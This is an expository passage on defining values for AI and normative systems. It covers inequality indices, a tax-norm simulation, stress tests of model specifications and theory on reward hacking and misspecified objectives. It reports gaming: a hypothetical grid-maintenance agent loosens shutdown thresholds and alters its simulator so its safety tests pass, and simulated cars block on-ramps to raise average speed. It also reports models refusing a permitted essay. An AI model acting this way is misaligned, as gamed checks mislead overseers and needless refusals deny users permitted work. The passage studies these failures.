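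The poorest person in the second list has 600 dollars less than in the first, while the next poorest has 1,000 dollars more. A geometric mean is very sensitive to small incomes, so the loss affects the Atkinson index more than the gain does. Whether the loss should count for more depends on what people mean by equality.

The textbook also explains when such disputes cannot arise. A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income the poorest 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on receive. If one distribution's curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere, every index with four basic properties ranks the two the same way. These indices ignore who has which income, do not change if the population is duplicated or all incomes double, and never rise when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one. In the example, the curves cross because the poorest person has a larger share of income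 in the first list (7.7 per cent, against 6.5 in the second), but the poorest two together have a larger share in the second (18.1 per cent, against 17.3 in the first).

A designer can therefore draw the Lorenz curves for two candidate taxes first, and may not need to choose between these indices. The curves don't help with definitions outside this family. If equality means a small gap in dollars, doubling everyone's income makes a society less equal but leaves its Lorenz curve unchanged.

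In 1970, the economist Anthony Atkinson compared inequality in pairs of countries. *A simple method for measuring inequality* (2021) reports that the Lorenz curves crossed in 50 of these comparisons. Atkinson's index disagreed with the Gini index in 17 of the 50 when he set it to give a lot of weight to the poorest, and in only five when he gave them less.

*Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) also finds that the Gini, Theil, Atkinson and Amato–Kakwani indices rank the countries in a large international dataset in very similar orders. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* says the common measures generally agree across countries, but warns that crossing Lorenz curves give no conclusive ranking.

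So the six-income example is not typical of comparisons between countries, though it may be more typical of comparisons between norms. Countries often differ widely, whereas a designer may be choosing between two versions of the same tax, and a change of index is more likely to reverse a ranking when the difference is small.

Agreement among indices is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same list of incomes. If that list leaves out unpaid care work or treats a household as one person, every index has the same flaw. Swapping one index for another reveals a mismatch only where the two differ, so it helps to include a different kind of definition, such as a minimum income or a limit on the income gap.

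### Looking at the society that the best norms produce

In the prisoner's dilemma, the incremental tax scores best on strict equality. But under this tax, two players keep 3 each whether they both cooperate or both defect, so the tax removes the reward for mutual cooperation. The score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the ratio of the totals. The simulation doesn't either, because its players choose their moves without regard to the rewards, so one has to examine the norm itself to find the problem.

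Montes and Sierra give a larger example, in which an automatic search chooses the norms. They simulate a society of 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Ten are evaders, who try to avoid every tax payment, and the other 190 always pay. In each round, the program sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40. The norms set each group's tax rate and the share of the tax fund it gets back after the fund has grown by 5 per cent. They also set the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed one half, and the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax. In total, the search can adjust twelve parameters.

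Montes and Sierra grade equality by $1-2G$, as before, and define fairness as the punishment of evaders. They grade fairness by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of the society, so the grade is 1 when all evaders are there and -1 when none are. They then search for the best norms for each value separately and for both together, and score each result on both values.

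| Norms | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | -0.59 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Best for the product of the two grades | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Best for the lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that are best for equality tax all five groups at between 20 and 35 per cent of their wealth and share the money out fairly evenly. Everyone ends up with a similar amount, and the Gini index falls from about 0.33 to about 0.03. But evaders who escape detection gain, as in the society of four. Montes and Sierra report that most evaders become the richest people in the society.

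If the designer had listed equality as the only value, the results would not have shown this problem. The search would have returned a score of 0.95 and stopped. Improving the equality score could not have helped, because the Gini index depends on how much people have, not who they are. It would stay the same if an evader and an honest taxpayer swapped fortunes. The problem is visible only because Montes and Sierra had a second value in mind and scored the norms on that too.

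Even the fairness score is imprecise. A score of -0.28 means that 36 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest fifth on average, compared with about 20 per cent when there are no taxes or fines. Judged by that increase, the equality norms promote fairness. But the definition counts only whether an evader is in the poorest fifth, so it treats the richest person in the society the same as someone who just missed the bottom group. A plot of where the evaders ended up, rather than the score, showed them at the top.

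The norms that are best for fairness have the opposite fault. They put nearly all of the evaders in the poorest fifth, as intended, but they also impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. Enforcement is similar to that under the equality norms, with a 45 per cent chance of catching an evader and a 56 per cent fine, compared with 44 and 61 per cent. The fairness norms make evaders poor by taking 72 and 66 per cent from the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tend to be, and giving the largest share of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group gets only 2 per cent, which stops the evaders there from recovering.

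It also stops everybody else in the poorest group from recovering. That group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members have always paid their taxes. A society can get a perfect grade for fairness while leaving them with almost nothing. The definition falls short of fairness in two other ways. It gives no grade to a society without evaders, and where wealth is nearly equal, belonging to the poorest fifth is hardly a punishment.

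Montes and Sierra borrow a tool from game theory, the Shapley value, that can direct a designer's attention to such side effects. It divides the credit for a score among the norms by averaging how much each one adds when they are switched on one at a time, in every possible order. For the fairness norms, catching evaders gets 0.46, redistribution 0.45, fines 0.42 and tax collection 0.19. Redistribution affects all 200 agents, so its large share is a reason to check what it does to the other 190. For the equality norms, tax collection gets 0.50 and fines only 0.01, which matters to anyone concerned about evasion.

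The last two rows of the table show attempts to compromise between equality and fairness. Multiplying the two grades produces norms that score 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness. Maximising the lower of the two scores instead gives 0.74 on both. This raises equality by 0.03 and lowers fairness by 0.14, and the method provides no way to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile.

It helps to look at the societies as well as the scores. The norms that scored 0.74 split the population into a richer group and a poorer one, with wealth above and below 50, and put the evaders in the poorer group. The Gini index is only about 0.13, because the groups are not far apart and there is little inequality within either, but many people would hesitate to call a society with two distinct classes equal. Economists measure this kind of division separately, with indices of polarisation.

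Inspection works because people can often recognise a bad outcome they wouldn't have thought to rule out. For the same reason, it depends on who is looking and what they think to plot. It also can't reveal anything the simulation omits. The agents in Montes and Sierra's model never change their behaviour, so none of them works less, hides wealth or starts to evade tax when the rate reaches 72 per cent. Montes and Sierra deliberately left out such reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect that including it would change the best norms.

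### Searching for cases that divide readers

A definition in words can fail because two careful readers may apply it differently, which cannot happen with a formula like $1-2G$. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that brings jobs to a region but pollutes it. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, and both appeal to the same value, the good of the community.

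Companies that build language models write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in these documents in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Removing near-duplicates left more than 300,000 requests.

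They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, another model graded the answers from 0 to 6 according to how strongly they favoured each value, and the spread of the grades measured disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

By itself, this shows only that companies train their models differently. In a more revealing test, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI wrote for them. This was the only detailed public specification at the time, though Anthropic has since published its own, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Three models from different companies read the OpenAI specification and voted on whether each answer complied. All five answers failed for 1.1 per cent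 of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1 per cent of requests on which the five OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers sorted requests by the amount of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent at the low end to 9.7 per cent at the high end.

When five different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found direct contradictions in the specification. For example, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also avoid giving out dangerous information. If a request for such information might come from a legitimate researcher, refusing breaks the first rule and answering may break the second.

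The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, each pair gave the same verdict 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The OpenAI judge passed it because it contained no falsehoods. The Anthropic judge failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but leaves unclear whether that means only saying nothing false or also leaving out nothing important. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to such differences in how the judges read the specification, rather than to carelessness.

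Searching for disagreement between models misses problems where they all respond the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues think breaks the specification's own rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. The study also found requests where all the answers complied with the specification but differed greatly in helpfulness, which means the specification is too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

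### What disagreement can and cannot show

Some disagreement comes from the readers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) partly separate the two sources in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They took records of choices between two chatbot answers and had a language model write a list of principles to explain the choices. They then applied the list in two ways: they asked a model to read it and pick an answer, and they took a majority vote of the individual principles. The two methods picked the same answer only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A list of principles does not specify an order of priority, so whoever applies it has to decide which principle wins when they conflict.

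Clifford and colleagues also had different models judge which answer each principle favoured. The models agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, while repeated judgements by a single model agreed 81 per cent of the time, so a good part of the disagreement between models was noise. Tests like this should ask the same reader twice to measure that noise.

Rewriting the text can reduce disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrow two remedies from law in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They revise a rule until a panel of language models applies it more consistently, much as an agency issues regulations to clarify a statute. They also give the panel principles for interpreting rules, like those courts use. In a trial with 5,000 real chatbot conversations, both remedies made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

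A clearer rule isn't necessarily closer to what people meant. He and colleagues point out that a rule to minimise harm might cover only physical harm, or also damage to feelings and reputation. Limiting it to physical harm would make readers agree on what it means, even if the people who asked for the rule were mainly worried about humiliation. When Clifford and colleagues refined their principles, agreement between the two methods rose from 73 to 78 per cent. The majority vote's match with the recorded choices rose from 61 to 65 per cent, but the model that read the list improved by only about one percentage point, to roughly 66 per cent.

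All these readers were language models, and people may disagree about different cases from the ones models disagree about. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 possible university policies on free speech and 20 cases based on real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. For each case, they said whether the policy permitted it and whether the policy prohibited it.

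Each reader rates whether a policy permits a case, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). If the average rating is $\bar{x}$, the disagreement is $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$. It is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer, 0.64 when 24 people say yes and six say no, and 1 when they split evenly. It is also 1 when every reader is completely undecided, since a text that nobody can apply is as ambiguous as one that people apply in opposite ways. The policy's ambiguity is the average disagreement across cases.

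Dong and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a language model playing 30 different people. The two rankings of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Simulated readers can suggest where to look, but they can't replace asking the people concerned. Asking a model to rate how ambiguous a policy was, without giving it any cases, worked much worse. Decisive wording can hide a lot of disagreement about what to do, and on a set of policies that Dong and colleagues designed to mislead such ratings, the ratings put the policies in almost the reverse of the right order.

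The results depend heavily on the choice of cases and readers. Dong and colleagues stress that their scores can be used only to compare texts that the same group judged on the same cases. If all the cases are easy, a vague rule will look precise. If no tenant takes part, the test will not reveal the cases on which tenants and landlords disagree.

A designer who leaves a value vague so that more people can support it may not gain that support. Dong and colleagues studied online consultations about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, using simulated readers to measure how ambiguous the proposals were. They found no consistent tendency for more ambiguous proposals to win more support from both of the main opinion groups.

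Whether a system follows a text is also a separate question from whether the text is clear. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's specification into 197, and puts models under pressure to violate them. The violation rate fell from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. The newer models follow the texts much more closely, but the test would give the same results if the texts were mistaken.

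The tax study's definition of fairness would do very well on a test of clarity, because any two readers who know everyone's wealth will agree on which evaders are in the poorest fifth. To test whether the definition captures fairness, researchers would have to show people the society that scores 0.93, with its impoverished taxpayers, and ask whether that society is fair, without mentioning the formula.

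## How an error in the definition affects the score and the choice of norms

Asking people about a finished society can show that a definition is roughly right, but rarely that it is exactly right. The designer therefore needs to know how much the remaining error can distort the score, and whether it can lead a search to choose bad norms. That depends on where the errors are as well as their average size.

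### A definition that is nearly right in every state

Suppose the written definition's grade is within $e$ of the intended value's grade, on the same scale, in every state the society can reach under any of the candidate norms. This assumption makes sense only if people have a settled view of the value and that view can be put on a numerical scale.

The final-state score is an average of grades, so if every grade is within $e$ of the correct one, the score is within $e$ of the true alignment. With $e$ = 0.1, a tax that scores 0.7 has a true alignment between 0.6 and 0.8. The same is true of the average-change score if the error in each transition's preference is at most $e$.

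Comparisons need a wider margin because the errors in two taxes' scores can have opposite signs. One tax might score 0.70 when it should score 0.60, while another scores 0.69 when it should score 0.79. A ranking is certain to be right only if the scores differ by more than $2e$, which is 0.2 here.

The same margin limits the regret from choosing the best-scoring norms. Write $A(N)$ for the score of norms $N$ under the written definition and $T(N)$ for their true alignment. If $\hat N$ has the highest score and $N^*$ has the highest true alignment, then

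$$T(\hat N)\ \ge\ A(\hat N)-e\ \ge\ A(N^*)-e\ \ge\ T(N^*)-2e$$

The middle step holds because no norms score higher than $\hat N$, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. So the chosen norms are at most $2e$ worse than the best ones. If the search stops early, at norms whose score is within $h$ of the highest, the bound becomes $2e+h$.

An error that is the same for every state does not affect the ranking of the norms. For example, a definition that overrates every state by 0.1 makes every score 0.1 too high. If the definition overrates states by between 0.08 and 0.12, a norm that scores more than 0.04 above another is still better aligned.

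In the tax study by Montes and Sierra, the norms that maximise the lower of the equality and fairness scores reach 0.74 on that measure, while the norms that maximise the product of the two grades reach 0.71 on the same measure. Taking the lower of two scores does not enlarge the error, so with a difference of 0.03, the first set of norms still scores higher if $e$ is below 0.015 for both definitions.

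That condition is very strict. For equality, the error in the Gini index must be less than 0.0075. For fairness, each of the ten evaders adds 0.2 to the grade by being in the poorest fifth, so the guarantee no longer holds if people would count even one evader differently in any reachable state. Some of the study's other comparisons hold under much larger errors. The best norms for equality score 0.95 on it, against 0.34 with no taxes or fines, and that ranking holds for any $e$ below 0.305.

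### Sampling error, definition error and a wrong simulation

The scores in the tax study are also estimates, each from 500 simulated paths. Each score has a standard error of at most 0.045, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of at most 0.063, about twice the lead of 0.03. The actual errors are probably much smaller, because the worst case requires grades that jump between -1 and 1. The designer can reduce them by running more paths. With 80,000 paths for each set of norms, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.005.

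Sampling more paths does not reduce an error in the definition. Suppose a tax has a true alignment of 0.6, but the definition overrates the states the tax leads to by 0.1. The estimate will usually be within 0.09 of 0.7 with 500 paths, and within 0.001 of 0.7 with five million. The extra paths make the estimate more precise, but it is still about 0.1 too high, so a narrow confidence interval around a score does not show how large $e$ is.

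The simulation can also be wrong, for instance if it assumes that people keep paying when the tax rate goes up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) deals with this kind of error. It calls a model exploitable if some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions in each state) is ranked one way in the model and the opposite way in reality.

Small reversals of this kind are nearly unavoidable, so the paper also works out how large they can get. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 1 per cent. If one policy scores higher in the model and another scores higher in reality, and about ten steps count towards the total, the two gaps cannot both exceed about 8 per cent of the highest possible total. If about 100 steps count, this limit rises to about 50 per cent. Small errors in a model of behaviour therefore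 matter much more in a simulation of a century than in one of a decade, however many times the designer runs it.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The $2e$ guarantee requires a limit on the error in every reachable state. A designer can usually measure only the average error over a sample of states, which is much weaker information.

Suppose the value definition for equality is again $1-2G$, and the tax office calculates the Gini index from declared wealth, while people care about actual wealth. In 99 per cent of the states that the designer checks, declarations are honest and the definition is exactly right. In the other 1 per cent, the rich have hidden most of their money abroad. The declared Gini index there is 0.05, which gives a grade of 0.9. The actual index is 0.8, so the true grade is -0.6. The definition is wrong by 1.5 in these states, so its average error over all the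 states checked is 0.015.

If the error in every state were below 0.015, that would settle the comparison between 0.74 and 0.71. An average error below 0.015 doesn't settle it, because a norm can lead society into the states where the error is much larger. Suppose a steep tax on declared wealth makes hiding money the normal response. Every path then ends in a state that the definition scores wrongly, so the tax scores 0.9 when its true alignment is -0.6. If the best correctly scored alternative scores 0.7, a search for the highest score will pick the tax, with a regret of 1.3.

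A search for high scores systematically favours states that the definition overrates. Suppose only one state in 1,000 deserves a grade of 0.9. The hidden-wealth states, which wrongly receive that grade, make up ten in 1,000, so ten out of every eleven states with that grade are mistakes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a more general version of this effect, in which selecting harder on the measure stops helping and can become harmful when very large errors are more common than very good outcomes.

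Limiting how much the norms change society can restore a guarantee. If no state becomes more than $k$ times as likely as it was in the designer's sample, the error in the score is at most $k$ times the average error. With an average error of 0.015 and $k$ = 2, that limit is 0.03. The steep tax makes the hidden-wealth states 100 times as likely, which gives the full error of 100 × 0.015 = 1.5.

A small enough average error would also guarantee a low $e$, but it might have to be tiny. If the rarest reachable state makes up 1 per cent of the sample, the average error has to be below 0.00015 to guarantee an $e$ of 0.015. In a society of 200 people, almost every possible distribution of wealth is far rarer than that, and most will not be in the sample at all. So low error on the data used to check or train a definition does not by itself imply low regret.

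Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to keep total commuting time low, and the measure is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But when an algorithm trained the cars to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramps were stuck indefinitely. The true reward fell from about -2,300 with ordinary driving to about -57,400. Almost nobody stops on an on-ramp indefinitely, so data on ordinary driving would not have shown the problem.

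The same thing can happen when developers train language models against a learned measure of quality. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the measure looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of answers that are truly acceptable.

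### Definitions that leave something out

People care about hidden wealth, but the definition omits it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about such omissions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues an objective that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs.

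They show that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of it were left, the machine could trade a little more of it for an attribute the objective includes. This need not be a disaster, since the gains may outweigh the loss, but it becomes one under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person then ends up below any level of wellbeing chosen in advance.

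Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four quantities can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. As these two rise together and the other two fall, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then declines to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at zero. Someone who saw only the rise in the total would conclude that the objective was working well.

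The theorem applies only partly to alignment scores. Grades are bounded between -1 and 1, so true alignment cannot fall without limit, although a regret close to 2 would still be serious. The theorem also requires a trade-off between the omitted attribute and those in the definition. In the society of four people, a 100 per cent tax doesn't reduce total wealth, because nobody in that model works less. In the tax study, the norms that are best for equality even raise the fairness score, although the search ignored fairness. A designer who knows that the definition omits something should therefore ask how much sacrificing it could raise the alignment score.

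Wang and Huang (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Under five assumptions, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, an optimised agent puts too little effort into the aspects that aren't evaluated. They add that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because the number of possible tool interactions grows much faster than anyone's capacity to check them.

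Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to write down to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that grade only outcomes, as the final-state score does, with true grades between -1 and 1. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $t$, which is no higher than what an agent could expect to achieve by acting in complete ignorance. If a perfect optimiser is to stay above the threshold on average, the objective must contain at least this much information about the true grades:

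$$\frac{1}{p}\left(t\log_2\frac{t}{q}+(1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-q}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

Here $q$ is slightly more than the expected result of optimising an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $t$ = 0.5, $q$ = 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. If $p$ is instead one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits.

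The result depends on the strong assumption that the grade of each outcome is independent of the grades of all the others. Equality violates this assumption, because two nearly identical distributions of wealth deserve nearly identical grades, and a short formula can grade every distribution. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a grade, but the groups must still be independent of one another. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an agent that can act freely in the world than for a tax office that adjusts a few rates.

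### When a definition can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for objectives that are safe to optimise without limit. They call a pair of objectives hackable if the two objectives rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the score and the true value are not a hackable pair, raising the score can never reduce the true value.

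A robot cleans a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally important. An objective that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, though it misses some differences between plans. Counting only the attic is unsafe, because the objective then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. In this house, leaving rooms out is safe as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single included room.

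Safe simplifications like this exist because the robot has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that they disappear when policies can vary continuously. In their setting, there are finitely many states and actions, and a policy sets the probability of each action in each state. If these probabilities can vary freely, even within a narrow range, then any two objectives that rank the policies differently are hackable, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. This remains true when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite list of policies, there is nearly always some safe objective that differs from the true one, but the designer may not have written it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in the original theorem, which fails in certain degenerate cases.

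The theorem does not apply directly to designing norms, because a designer controls a few parameters rather than the probability of every action by every agent, but most of its reasoning still applies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases a more general proof on the directions in which two scores increase. If some small change raises one score and lowers the other, there is a reversal. With a single parameter, the two scores can easily agree. In the society of four where everyone pays, a higher tax rate reduces both the income gap and the Gini index, so a designer who used the wrong one would still choose the right rate. With two or more parameters (the tax study has twelve) and scores that vary smoothly, the scores agree only if they increase fastest in exactly the same direction at every point, which would be very unlikely.

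This result is consistent with the $2e$ guarantee. If $e$ is 0.01, the score will almost certainly rank some pairs of norms wrongly, but choosing the wrong norm from such a pair lowers the true score by at most 0.02. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict because it treats a trivial reversal the same as a disastrous one. They add that a hackable objective does not guarantee hacking, since the optimiser may never find the policies that the objective ranks wrongly.

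### Limited search, few parameters and human review

A designer of norms could reply that these theorems describe an unlimited, unsupervised optimiser. A real search has limited power and adjusts only a few parameters, and people review the result before it becomes law. Each of these differences reduces the danger under conditions that the designer can partly check.

Limiting the search helps if it keeps society close to states in which the definition is reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $r$ be the correlation between the definition's grades and the true grades under current behaviour. Let $\Delta A$ and $\Delta T$ be the changes in the score and in true alignment that new behaviour brings, and let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviations of the two sets of grades under current behaviour. Then

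$$\frac{\Delta T}{\sigma_T}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta A}{\sigma_A}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of states changes. It is zero if the mix stays the same and large if rare states become common. If the correlation is 0.9, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the score rises by one standard deviation, true alignment must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If the new norms always lead to states that together used to occur 1 per cent of the time, $\chi^2$ is 99, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if the score rises by more than 4.3 standard deviations.

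In the traffic simulation, a penalty for unfamiliar states and actions brought the true reward to about -1,150, twice as good as ordinary driving and close to the -930 that came from training on the true aim. In a simulated pandemic, the penalty improved the reward only from -12.3 to -10.2, while training on the true aim reached -2.7. These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and a designer who cannot measure the true aim would find it harder to choose the right strength.

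The penalty has to apply to the states that society reaches. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that gave only slightly less insulin than usual led to very different glucose levels over time. Similarly, a small rise in a tax rate can send a lot of money abroad, so keeping new rates close to the old ones is not a reliable safeguard. Stopping once the score is good enough, as Montes and Sierra do at 0.9, is also unreliable if a false score can cross the threshold. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information can bring some benefit if the optimisation is weak enough, but their proof shows only that a suitable strength exists.

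Having few parameters helps mainly because the results are easier to check. A designer who can change only one tax rate can simulate every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and look at all 101 resulting societies. Nobody can check every combination of the tax study's twelve parameters, and its search could examine up to 50,000 candidates without anyone seeing more than the winner. Even with few parameters, society can end up in an unfamiliar state, as it did when one steep tax drove the money abroad.

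Human review has the strongest theoretical support, but that support depends on demanding conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and then revise the objective or switch the machine off. If the machine may waste resources, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If it sacrifices an attribute omitted from the objective only to improve one that is included, and changes the world slowly enough between inspections, the person can secure steady improvement by always listing the attributes that matter most at the time. On the content website, this means the machine pursues revenue and engagement until all four quantities reach 5, then stops. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also includes a theorem that rules out doing worse than a reference policy when people correct the objective through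 feedback.

Montes and Sierra recommend a similar routine, in which the designer examines the best norms, revises the definition or the parameters, and searches again until the results are acceptable. This works well for a tax that the government can introduce gradually and repeal, but badly if the harm comes suddenly. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent that maintains a power grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. As a result, the figures improve until there is a catastrophic blackout.

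Reviewers also need information that the definition does not use. In the hidden-wealth example, an official who checks the result against the tax office's own statistics will find a Gini index of 0.05, just as the program did. The official would need something like foreign bank records to discover that the true figure is 0.8.

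## Learning value definitions from people

The people a system serves are the obvious source of corrections to its value definitions, but in the early models of normative systems the designer wrote the definitions without them. Osman, who helped write the model of Sierra and colleagues, now wants systems to learn definitions from these people, by asking them or observing what they do, because what a value means varies with context. For example, fire departments in different places hold different values, and new recruits bring their own.

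### What there is to learn

Learning values from people involves four tasks: finding out which values matter in the setting, learning what each one means there, estimating how much weight each person gives it, and then combining people's answers or sorting people into groups.

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) proposes a framework for three of these tasks, which it calls identification, estimation and aggregation. In its example, policy makers hold an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. Software lists relevant values from the discussion, estimates how each participant ranks them from votes and stated reasons, and combines the rankings into a single ranking for society.

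People are often unaware of the values behind their choices, and their questionnaire answers about values in the abstract may not match what they do. The framework therefore has the software check its estimates with the participants. Suppose the estimated value ranking for one participant, Amber, is far from society's. The list of values may lack one she cares about, the software may have misinterpreted her votes, or she may really disagree with most people. Her software assistant tries to find out which, for instance by asking why she supported a particular proposal.

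The framework has no step for learning what each value means, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) points out. The framework allows that people interpret values differently in different contexts, but none of its steps produces a function that could grade a rule for safety. Without a definition of each value, the estimate of Amber's ranking can also be wrong. Suppose she votes against a curfew. If safety means few infections, she seems to put freedom first. But if she is thinking of people who are not safe at home, she may have voted against the curfew because she puts safety first.

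*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* warns of a different problem when people's rankings are combined, which is that a single false report can shift the result under some rules. Suppose nine people give safety a weight of 0.4 and a tenth gives it 0.6. A rule that stays close to the majority gives 0.4, while a rule that minimises the largest distance from anyone gives 0.5. If the tenth person exaggerates and claims a weight of 1, the majority rule still gives 0.4, but the other rule gives 0.7. The paper also suggests keeping several value systems when people fall into natural groups, since one compromise may represent nobody.

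### Workshops with clinicians

Workshops can show which values matter and what they mean in practice. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues tried them for Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung disease. Aerial uses a questionnaire and three sensors to estimate the risk of a flare-up, then advises the patient to manage at home, take medication or contact a doctor. Sending patients to the doctor too readily burdens the health service, while waiting too long harms the patients.

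The researchers first talked to a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned their dilemmas into three short scenarios. Three people from the researchers' own institute then spent two hours discussing what the app should do in each. They debated, for example, whether it was fair to send a smoker to the doctor more often than a health-conscious non-smoker. They found it hard to name values, so the facilitator, and later the researchers, translated their remarks into labels, which therefore partly reflect the translators' interpretations. The ten labels include patient autonomy, patient well-being, fairness and pressure on healthcare.

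A second workshop brought together a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD. The researchers had chosen three of the values and used the literature to break each down into measurable contributors, such as pain, stress and whether the patient follows the prescribed treatment. The participants picked the most important contributors and placed them on a board, spacing them to show how much more one mattered than the next. They then put coloured chips on five-point scales to mark which advice was acceptable at each level.

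The participants corrected the researchers' list in two ways. They said that pain, which was on the list, is less relevant in COPD, and they added shortness of breath, which ended up in their top three. They also refused to let a shortage of staff limit a patient's care, even though pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the researchers had brought to the session. A designer relying only on the literature would have missed both points.

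The group also agreed that the overall advice should be the most cautious advice that any single contributor warrants. A weighted sum of the levels cannot reproduce this rule. Suppose a patient with a 5 for breathlessness and a 1 for neglecting treatment should see a doctor, and so should a patient with a 1 and a 5, but a patient with a 3 on both needs only medication. With equal weights, all three patients have a total of 6. With other weights, the third patient's total is still halfway between the other two, so it cannot be below both.

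Each workshop had three people, so the results are weak evidence of what clinicians or patients in general think. Ziegfeld and colleagues present them as illustrations of a method and leave open how to turn such discussions into numbers that a mathematical model can use.

### Meanings taken from a survey

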